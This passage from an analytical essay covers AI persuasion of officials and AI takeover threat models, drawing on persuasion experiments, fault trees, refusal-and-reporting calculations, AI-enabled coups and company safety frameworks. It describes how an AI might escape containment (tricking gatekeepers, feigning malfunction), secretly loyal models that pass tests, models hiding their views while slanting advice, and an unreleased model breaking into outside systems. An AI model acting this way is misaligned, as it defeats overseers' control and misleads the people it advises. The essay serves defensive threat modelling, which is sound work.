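The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. In the most persuasive versions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

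Opinions about American presidential candidates were harder to change. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved voters by about ten points. Most Americans had presumably already heard a lot about Trump and Harris. A leader also has firm opinions about the policies she campaigned on, so the smaller American effects may be a better guide to how far an AI could change her mind.

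None of these results shows that AI is more persuasive than people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a literature review, describes a study in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by about 14 points and an advertisement raised it by about 6, although the advertisement was tested on an earlier group of participants.

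But the chatbots had more time to make their case. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. Conversation itself probably helps too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the same AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the chatbots in the immigration test beat the video by about 50%. The format alone could therefore explain that result. Human advisers also talk to presidents, so a fairer test would compare the AI with a well-informed person given the same ten minutes. The AI's clearest advantage is that it can talk to far more voters than well-informed people could.

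Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which meant giving their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Factual arguments were among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Opinions changed most among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

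Advisers to presidents and prime ministers did best when the leader already wanted what they proposed. Similarly, an AI that wanted a data centre might do better to get quick approval from an official who already favoured it than to convert an opponent. But approving a data centre is a much bigger commitment than signing a petition, because the official may have to defend the decision for years.

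### How persuasive could an AI become?

We may learn little about a superintelligence from these experiments. In the larger set of British experiments, ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points to a model's effect. If that trend continued, doubling a ten-point effect would take about two million times as much computing power. Other methods increased persuasiveness more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. The researchers also used a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive. This made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

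Making an AI larger might not, by itself, make it much more persuasive, but someone who set out to make it persuasive could get further. One proposed scale describes how persuasive such an AI might become.

| Persuasive ability | What the AI could do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of well-supported claims, but not as well as a good salesman | Little, since AI can probably do this already |
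| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a friend who really wants something | It can't easily offer money, status or company |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a new cause | Such leaders may owe more to circumstances than to skill |
| Many charismatic leaders at once | Do the same to huge numbers of people, in the way that suits each of them | Tailoring may add little |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
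| Complete control | Make anyone do anything, using only words or sounds | Brains may be too unpredictable, and a conversation may carry too little information |

The scale's author would be surprised if an AI could do more than many charismatic leaders at once. The main argument for a limit is that intelligence can't fully make up for having few ways to act. An AI in a text conversation sees only what the other person types and can only reply. Even the best possible 500 words might not be enough to make someone do something terrible, just as Stockfish usually lost to titotal when it played without its queen. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could write ten words that would make him kill himself. Prisoners are as intelligent as their guards and have years to try, but they don't generally talk their way out of prison.

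This argument works well for short messages and sealed computers, but less well for an assistant. A politician who exchanged 2,000 words a day with an AI would reach more than 700,000 in a year, and the AI might also be reading her email. Feelings can change over that time without a decisive argument, as when people fall in love with somebody they know is bad for them. An AI adviser could also offer good results, which a prisoner usually can't. If it ran a ministry better than any person could, officials would have reason to follow its suggestions even if it expressed them badly.

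### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Months of contact with an AI adviser won't do much to change a person's opinion on a subject that never comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. The researchers had told these chatbots to raise the subject only when they could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

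| | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbots had few chances to persuade anyone, since basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbots also wrote much less about it than the openly persuasive chatbot did. Users with more openings for the subject encountered it more often, but their opinions changed no more than other users' did.

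Even this restrained approach made users slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably lose more users.

The experiment is good evidence that a company can't easily change public opinion by secretly giving its chatbot new instructions. But the instructions used in the experiment were deliberately cautious, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

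An adviser to a minister would have far more opportunities to influence policy, because a minister's office might discuss economic policy with a chatbot all day, while most people rarely do. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by about 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later. This was roughly five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, but only half that of open persuasion. An assistant that prepares briefings can slant them in this way without changing the subject.

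### Advice that people ask for

An AI might slant its advice even if nobody had told it to. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side, then started new conversations in which a user leaned one way and asked for help thinking the question through.

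The model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of its replies when the user leaned towards the side it had rejected, compared with 16% when the user agreed with its choice. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own. A user would probably have taken these replies for neutral advice.

The models behaved very differently on public policy. Grok 4.6 tended to push its chosen side, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. The doubter who compared AI with technical advisers expects developers to control what their AIs say about the most important issues. The differences between models suggest that developers can do this through training.

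But training can also produce an AI that has strong views and doesn't disclose them. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 5. The industry usually tests for bias by asking a model to argue either side of an issue. All six models did this well, so a model can pass the test and still give slanted advice.

Pradhan and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone followed it. Human advisers don't always reveal their opinions either, but a minister can ask an adviser's colleagues or read what the adviser has published. Researchers may also be able to find out opinions that an AI doesn't reveal. Ministral, another of the six models, followed the user's lean on policy almost perfectly, but Pradhan and colleagues could still tell which side it had chosen by examining its internal activity. They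 were right 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%.

Many people worry more about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. A sycophantic adviser might seem to have little influence of its own, since it only encourages people to do what they already wanted. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding.

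In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. An even more sycophantic version of the AI narrowed the gap less but didn't widen it.

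The researchers' explanation is that participants learned something from the AI and discounted its flattery. If so, an AI can change someone's decision while appearing to agree with them. Most of this influence was probably good, because participants also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) also found signs of good influence. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with AI models that hadn't been told to persuade them. Their opinions tended to change in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced material, question experts and debate. Unlike those polls, the AI conversations didn't bring people's views closer together.

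Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to work out when people can see through flattery. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser wants a different decision from the one the user would want. Egorov and Sonin's AI instead values both accuracy and how well off the user thinks she is, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe.

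A user who understands this incentive can correct for the predictable part of the bias. For example, if the AI always made a popular project look $10 million cheaper than it was, she could add the $10 million back. But she would still learn less, because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. If it gave nearly the same cheerful forecast whether the project was going well or badly, the forecast would tell her little. A user who underestimates the incentive does worse, because she believes the flattery.

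In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so a ministry that kept its own experts might also get better advice from its AI. Less encouragingly, Moreno de Barreda finds that an expert may reveal less to a listener who has information of her own. The slant in Egorov and Sonin's model matters most when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions. A president who wanted a short war but suspected it would be long could be in this position when she badly needed an honest forecast.

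### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

People might discount advice from a machine, or they might trust it more because it seems impartial. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages changed opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. The labels made no difference to this effect, even though most people believed them.

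A warning about bias has more effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the opposite political side from their own. The strongest version of this warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their opinion, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

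Distrust therefore gives some protection, but ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its effect after the warning. The warning also made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. An official who distrusted every AI would reject good advice as well as bad.

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public, and many were paid to take part. None were presidents or ministers, who have more at stake and other people to consult. The Brazilian mayors in Hjort and colleagues' study made real decisions, but their advice came from a human instructor.

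*Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports three studies of how people respond to a machine's advice, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. It found no evidence of automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's advice too much. In an earlier study, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants didn't. They may have been unusually careful, because they took part soon after a scandal over authorities that had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

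This is good evidence against the idea that officials believe whatever a computer tells them. But these officials were judging an algorithm's prediction, and had not spent months working with an assistant that was nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment that comes closer to testing how an AI's record of accuracy affects trust. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

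When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to about 46%. Experience helped, as Saunders thought it helped presidents, but even skilled radiologists made mistakes they would normally have avoided. The experiment didn't test wrong suggestions from a respected colleague, which might have done just as much harm. It is therefore better evidence of the danger of deferring to a trusted adviser than of any danger specific to AI.

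### Chatbots in government

Politicians already use chatbots for work that a human adviser might once have done. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said he often spends one or two hours a day using them to structure his thoughts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* He asks for more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch asked to see his prompts, his ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his role as minister.

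The British government released seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had given to an AI. They were fairly simple questions, such as which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government later refused requests for longer lists of prompts. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said he tried AI on a pensions bill and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. These cases show that people in power use AI, but not how often it changes their decisions.

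The most dramatic possible example of an AI adviser's influence is the set of tariffs the US announced in April 2025, but the influence is impossible to prove. Observers worked out that the tariff rates followed a simple formula, and that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. Officials could have thought of it themselves. Even if they got it from a chatbot, Trump had wanted tariffs for many years, so the AI would have influenced how he pursued his aim but not the aim itself.

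Police in Britain included evidence invented by AI in their case for banning an Israeli football team's supporters from a match. The evidence described an earlier visit to Britain that had never happened. The police apparently mistook the false claim for ordinary research, so the AI did not have to persuade them.

AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those an official might write. One asked for evidence-based advice to put before a named German politician. Replacing the politician with one from the other main party reversed the AI's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. This didn't happen in every test, but when it does, the official sees only one of the two answers and has no reason to suspect that the other exists. This resembles the tilt in Egorov and Sonin's model, except that the AI's answer is tilted to suit the politician, who isn't in the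 conversation.

Human advisers also tell ministers what they want to hear. AI advisers may differ more from human ones in how many officials take advice from the same source. Redbox, an AI tool for British civil servants, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. The government began closing it within months, partly because commercial tools had become widely available. Britain's Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said leading AI models would soon be on every network in his department.

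A shared adviser can improve each official's advice while making the government as a whole more likely to go badly wrong. If a minister has five human advisers who are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 decisions. If they all instead repeat the answer of one AI that is right 90% of the time, each gives better advice, but all five are wrong in one decision out of ten, and the minister hears no disagreement to warn her.

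AlgorithmWatch raises the same concern, that an apparent consensus among officials may only mean that they asked a chatbot similar questions. Using models from different companies would help if the models made different mistakes, but it would help more if some advisers worked out their own answers first, as Tizard and Blackett did with Lindemann's bombing figures.

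## What each answer means for threat models

A minister whose advisers work out their own answers is less likely to act on bad advice from an AI. But that precaution would not stop an AI that took over a power station by hacking it. People who disagree about how a superintelligence would act therefore have reason to test for different abilities and to put their defences in different places.

| | It could act directly | It would need people, who could refuse | It would need people and could win them over |
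|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities to test | Hacking, copying itself, running laboratories and robots | Planning over years, doing without human workers | Persuading officials over months, recruiting helpers, slanting advice |
| Where defences go | Computer networks, data centres, laboratories that make molecules to order | Jobs in which a refusal would really stop the AI | Leaders' sources of advice, rules on delegation, ways to report odd requests |
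| Warning signs | Break-ins with no human behind them, computing power that nobody can account for | Chip factories that need fewer people each year, approvals that become automatic | Officials who stop checking, many offices repeating one analysis |
| Whom or what an attack would target | AI companies, cloud providers, power grids | Gatekeepers whom nobody can replace, or their jobs | Leaders, their closest staff, the heads of AI companies |

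Anyone who trusts people to refuse to help a superintelligent AI still needs a threat model, because that trust depends on facts that could change. If AI now needs tens of millions of workers, as Cotra and Lee think, estimating that number every year would give us warning long before a mass refusal became impossible.

Some defences protect against one kind of attack but make another easier. If a data centre requires a manager to approve every large job, an AI will find it harder to use the computers directly, but a persuasive AI will know whom to persuade. If a power company replaces its operators with software, an AI can no longer bribe or deceive them, but they can no longer refuse an instruction either. To choose between such measures, a company needs a way to consider several kinds of attack together.

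### Fault trees

Engineers do this for nuclear power stations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and branches downwards into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it have to happen, while an OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough.

Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) contains a fault tree for an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. An AND gate near the top joins six conditions, all of which must hold: such an AI is possible, somebody builds the system that starts the process, attempts to contain it fail, attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from doing harm.

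If, for illustration, the six conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. But Barrett and Baum assume that the catastrophe would be what an AI might do after people lose control of it, not the loss of control itself. A tree for AI takeover would need only the first three conditions, so the same invented numbers would give takeover a probability of 12.5%.

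Gatekeepers appear lower in the model, under the failure of containment. Barrett and Baum list several ways the AI might escape, which they take from Bostrom. It might persuade or trick a gatekeeper, use a link to the outside world that its designers had overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that somebody switches the containment off. Any one of these would be enough, so each adds to the risk. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 27%. Training gatekeepers so well that they never gave in would reduce this only to 19%, because the AI could still use the other two routes.

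Halving the probability of a required step halves the probability of the whole plan, so defenders gain more from making a required step harder than from closing one of several routes. If an AI has a dozen ways to get money but only one kind of factory can make the chips it needs, for example, the factory is the better place for a defence.

The structure of a fault tree can matter more than the probabilities entered in it. Barrett and Baum consider four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. They don't know whether one of these would be enough or the AI would need all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. The safeguards as a whole would then fail about 6% of the time if one working measure is enough, but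 about 94% of the time if all four are needed.

The dispute about direct action is largely about a gate of this kind. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of hacking into a power station and a 30% chance of persuading an operator to help. It succeeds 51% of the time if either would give it control, but only 9% of the time if it needs both. The gate may also differ between steps. An AI might be able to switch a turbine off by hacking alone, but it still needs a mechanic to repair one. RAND's four requirements for extinction form an AND gate, which is why its researchers could say that a plan lacking any of them would fail.

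Barrett and Baum give no probabilities for their events, because too many are highly uncertain. Omitting a route from the tree also makes the total probability too low, while omitting a required step makes it too high. They add "other" boxes for routes that nobody has thought of, but can't say how much probability to give them. Bostrom would expect it to be a lot, since he thinks a superintelligence would find better plans than people can. Doubters would expect the list of required steps to be too short, because real projects nearly always need more permissions and spare parts than planned.

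### Ten people who have to agree

A plan that needs many people's consent looks very unlikely to succeed if the AI can ask each of them only once. For example, if a plan needed ten people to agree, and each request had an independent 30% chance of success, all ten would agree about once in 170,000 attempts.

But the AI could ask again, or ask somebody else who could do the same job. If refusals had no other consequences, they would only delay the AI, which would get all ten consents after about 33 requests on average.

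Now suppose that some refusals expose the plan, because the person tells somebody who can stop it. Let p be the chance that a person agrees and r the chance that a refusal leads to exposure. Each request ends in consent, with probability p, or in exposure, with probability (1 − p)r, or else the AI tries again. The chance of getting one consent before exposure is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)r),

and the chance of getting all ten is this number to the tenth power. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the AI gets each consent about 90% of the time and all ten about 33% of the time. The table gives the plan's chance of success for other values.

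| Chance that a person agrees | No refusal exposes the plan | 5% of refusals expose it | 20% of refusals expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 2% | 0.003% |

Raising the share of refusals that lead to exposure from 5% to 20% protects people about as well as making them only a third as likely to agree. Reporting refused requests can therefore matter more than refusing, especially where most people already refuse. Reporting may also be easier to achieve, because someone who has just turned down a strange offer needs only a phone number and a reason to use it, while training everyone to resist a very persuasive AI could be difficult.

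Reports help only if someone acts on them. If people reported one refusal in five but investigators followed up only a quarter of the reports, 5% of refusals would lead to exposure and the plan's chance of success would return to 33%. Investigators could easily fall that far behind if people also reported every badly worded email from a harmless program.

The AI could also choose requests that people refuse for ordinary reasons. A bank clerk who rejects a transfer because a form is incomplete has nothing suspicious to report, so the AI can correct the form and send it again. The chance of success would also change from one request to the next, because the AI could learn from each refusal and people could become more suspicious.

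Direct action would reduce the number of people the AI had to ask. If 20% of refusals led to exposure, an AI that could do seven of the ten steps itself, reliably and without anyone noticing, would need people's consent for only three. Its chance of success would rise from 2% to about 32%, nearly the same as if people went back to reporting few of their refusals. A threat model that counts only persuasion or only hacking would leave out this combined effect.

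Existing rules put more weight on harm than on refused requests. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Those that sign it have two days to report their model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of secure storage. There is no such deadline for near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, though they can give the company a reason to update its risk report on the model.

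Companies also have to tell users and other people how to report serious incidents. A bribe a technician turned down might not count as one, and the company may never hear about it. In AISI's July tests, a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, but the first alert came from AISI's own security monitoring.

### A person in command

The AI in these examples pursues its own aims, but a person could use an obedient AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. Its scenarios require AI much more capable than today's, including robots that can replace soldiers.

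Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers. If enough of them refuse an order, he can't carry it out. Someone planning a coup has a further problem: if he has to ask many people to join, one of them may warn somebody. An AI workforce could remove both problems. The number of consents needed would fall from ten towards zero, because the leader would be giving orders to machines that always obeyed. After the coup, he could use AI to replace striking workers and eventually his own human allies.

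Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup more likely:

- A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him above anyone else, perhaps during an arms race in which the army had little time for safeguards.
- The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems. Those systems could pass it on when they designed their successors, until one of them ended up controlling military robots that had passed every security test.
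- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into other people's robots.

A secretly loyal AI would look much like a misaligned one, since both would behave well in tests while hiding their goals. The same audits might find both. But audits run by a company's chief executive would not protect the company against that executive. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that is robust even against senior executives, and outside groups that test whether models follow their published rules.

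Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, which would make the AI itself a check on them. This could conflict with efforts to keep AI under human control, because an AI that sometimes disobeys its company is harder to correct when its judgement is wrong. They propose fairly specific rules, such as following the law and refusing to insert secret loyalties into AI systems, which would reduce the conflict. But a leader might use courts or a loyal parliament to make his orders legal.

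Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's systems could take over. How well this works depends on how many suppliers' robots a coup would need. Suppose there are three suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of having a secret loyalty in its robots. If a coup needed the robots of all three, the chance that enough robots were disloyal would be 0.1%. If any one supplier's robots were enough, it would be 27%, compared with 10% if the government relied on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. For this safeguard to work, the other suppliers' robots would therefore have to be able and willing to stop the disloyal ones.

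A powerful leader could also remove many of these protections on the way to a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but argue that no one can remove all of them alone, and that some people would try to seize power only if they saw a clear opportunity. They don't estimate how many leaders would try. They think even very powerful people have a reason to support the protections now, while none of them can be sure of winning.

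The person commanding the AI might not keep control for long. Davidson and colleagues say that a coup using a deceptively misaligned AI could succeed at first, until the AI seized power for itself. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily ask other people to monitor it. A threat model that treats coups and AI takeover as separate problems might therefore misjudge both risks.

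### An adviser that means well

An AI adviser could also do great harm just by being persuasive and wrong, even if it neither wanted power nor served anyone who did. The bombing figures Lindemann gave Churchill were dangerous even though Lindemann seems to have believed them.

Suppose an energy ministry asks an AI whether it would be safe to run the national grid without human operators. The AI honestly believes it would and presents good evidence from years of trials, but it has overlooked a rare kind of failure that never occurred in them. The ministry dismisses the operators, and the country loses the people who could have kept the power on during such a failure, or later refused to supply electricity to a misaligned AI.

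Tests for manipulation could easily miss this. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The ministry's adviser uses what it takes to be facts and isn't trying to trick anyone, but the choice is still harmful.

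Reporting strange requests wouldn't help either, because the advice isn't strange. The ministry would need to test how accurate the AI is on questions like this one, and whether it indicates when an answer is uncertain. Its record on easier questions could be misleading. The warning signs would be failed forecasts, or an AI that expresses as much confidence about unfamiliar situations as about routine ones.

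An independent second opinion would help more. Suppose a government makes 50 major decisions on an AI's advice, and the advice is badly wrong 2% of the time. The chance of at least one bad mistake is about 64%. If human experts checked every decision and caught three-quarters of the mistakes, the chance would fall to about 22%. If the checker were a copy of the same AI that made all the same mistakes, it would stay at 64%. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that a ministry shouldn't count on good advice alone when a decision would be hard to reverse.

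A mistaken adviser could also contribute to an AI takeover. Barrett and Baum include "theory failure", in which the developers are wrong about what safety requires, among the ways attempts to make an AI safe could fail. If developers ask an AI whether its successor is safe, they could believe an answer that is honest but wrong.

### What the safety frameworks cover

AI companies now publish frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. These frameworks generally have more precise rules for autonomous action than for persuasion. OpenAI tracked both in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, but dropped persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

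OpenAI's framework concentrates on "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions from society as a whole. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

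Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole divided experts. Some praised its clearer categories, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it downgraded or excluded key areas of risk. OpenAI's criteria suit a weapon better than an adviser, because nobody dies when a minister starts to rely on an assistant, and she could stop at any time. But if the assistant gained real authority over a government, the harm could be severe and impossible to remedy, so persuasion might belong on the list as a step towards a disaster, even if it isn't a disaster by itself.

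OpenAI treats autonomous action in more detail. It tracks AI's ability to improve itself, and has said it would halt development if that ability reached a critical level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also studies, but does not fully track, AI's ability to act for long periods without direction and to survive and copy itself. Its description of long-range autonomy includes successfully deceiving people where necessary, so persuasion returns to the framework as part of something else an AI might do, such as a cyberattack.

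OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no levels for it. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which may use many accounts and leave a pattern. It is less convincing for an AI that advises one minister, because their conversations may be confidential and too few to show a pattern.

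Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold, though still as exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of such a model, because it expects that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It recommends much stronger protection for a model that could automate AI research.

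These reasons, like OpenAI's, apply better to propaganda than to private advice. Voters can hear from journalists and rival parties, but an official may be the only person who sees what her AI assistant wrote. Slow harm gives people more time to react only if they notice it.

Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, in which people use a model to cause harm. It has a separate threshold for a model's ability to get round basic oversight through stealth and awareness of its situation. Above that threshold, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. An AI that talked its overseers into relaxing the rules would fit neither category neatly, because it would be manipulating people for its own ends.

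The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to always assess both manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of manipulation includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, and it cites the danger to democracy and fundamental rights as a reason for concern. The abilities it lists as possible sources of risk include persuasion and deception, which an AI could use to act through people, and hacking, self-copying and control of physical systems, which it could use to act directly. The Code also lists a tendency to invent facts and a lack of reliability, which are closer to the case of the mistaken adviser than anything in the companies' thresholds for manipulation.

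| | Persuasion and manipulation | Autonomous action | Main reason given for its approach to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not on its main list since 2025; a legal category without levels since 2026 | Tracks self-improvement; studies long-range autonomy and self-copying | Doesn't meet the criteria for severe harm; monitoring may work better than tests |
| Google DeepMind | One exploratory threshold, under misuse | Thresholds for stealth and for speeding up or automating AI research | Harm would be slower, and society can defend itself |
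| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Companies must always assess it | Companies must always assess loss of control | It could undermine democracy and fundamental rights |

Experience may be pushing companies' threat models further towards direct action, because a break-in leaves evidence that engineers can examine, while a slanted briefing may never cause an incident that anyone recognises. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing another version of its main framework in August, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards.

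Companies could test more thoroughly how well AI models manipulate people, but one kind of test won't be enough. King describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the US and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people about subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, and the models did worst on health. A model that failed to influence people about supplements might still be good at influencing a defence minister, so a threat model about ministers needs tests with officials on the kinds of decisions they make.

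The frameworks are weaker still on the people who run AI companies. Google DeepMind thinks that background checks, limits on access and other basic controls are enough to deal with insider misuse in the areas where it sets misuse thresholds. That may be right for an ordinary employee who wants to steal a model, but Davidson and colleagues worry about an executive who could change the controls. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else. An executive planning a coup would be well placed to influence that judgement.
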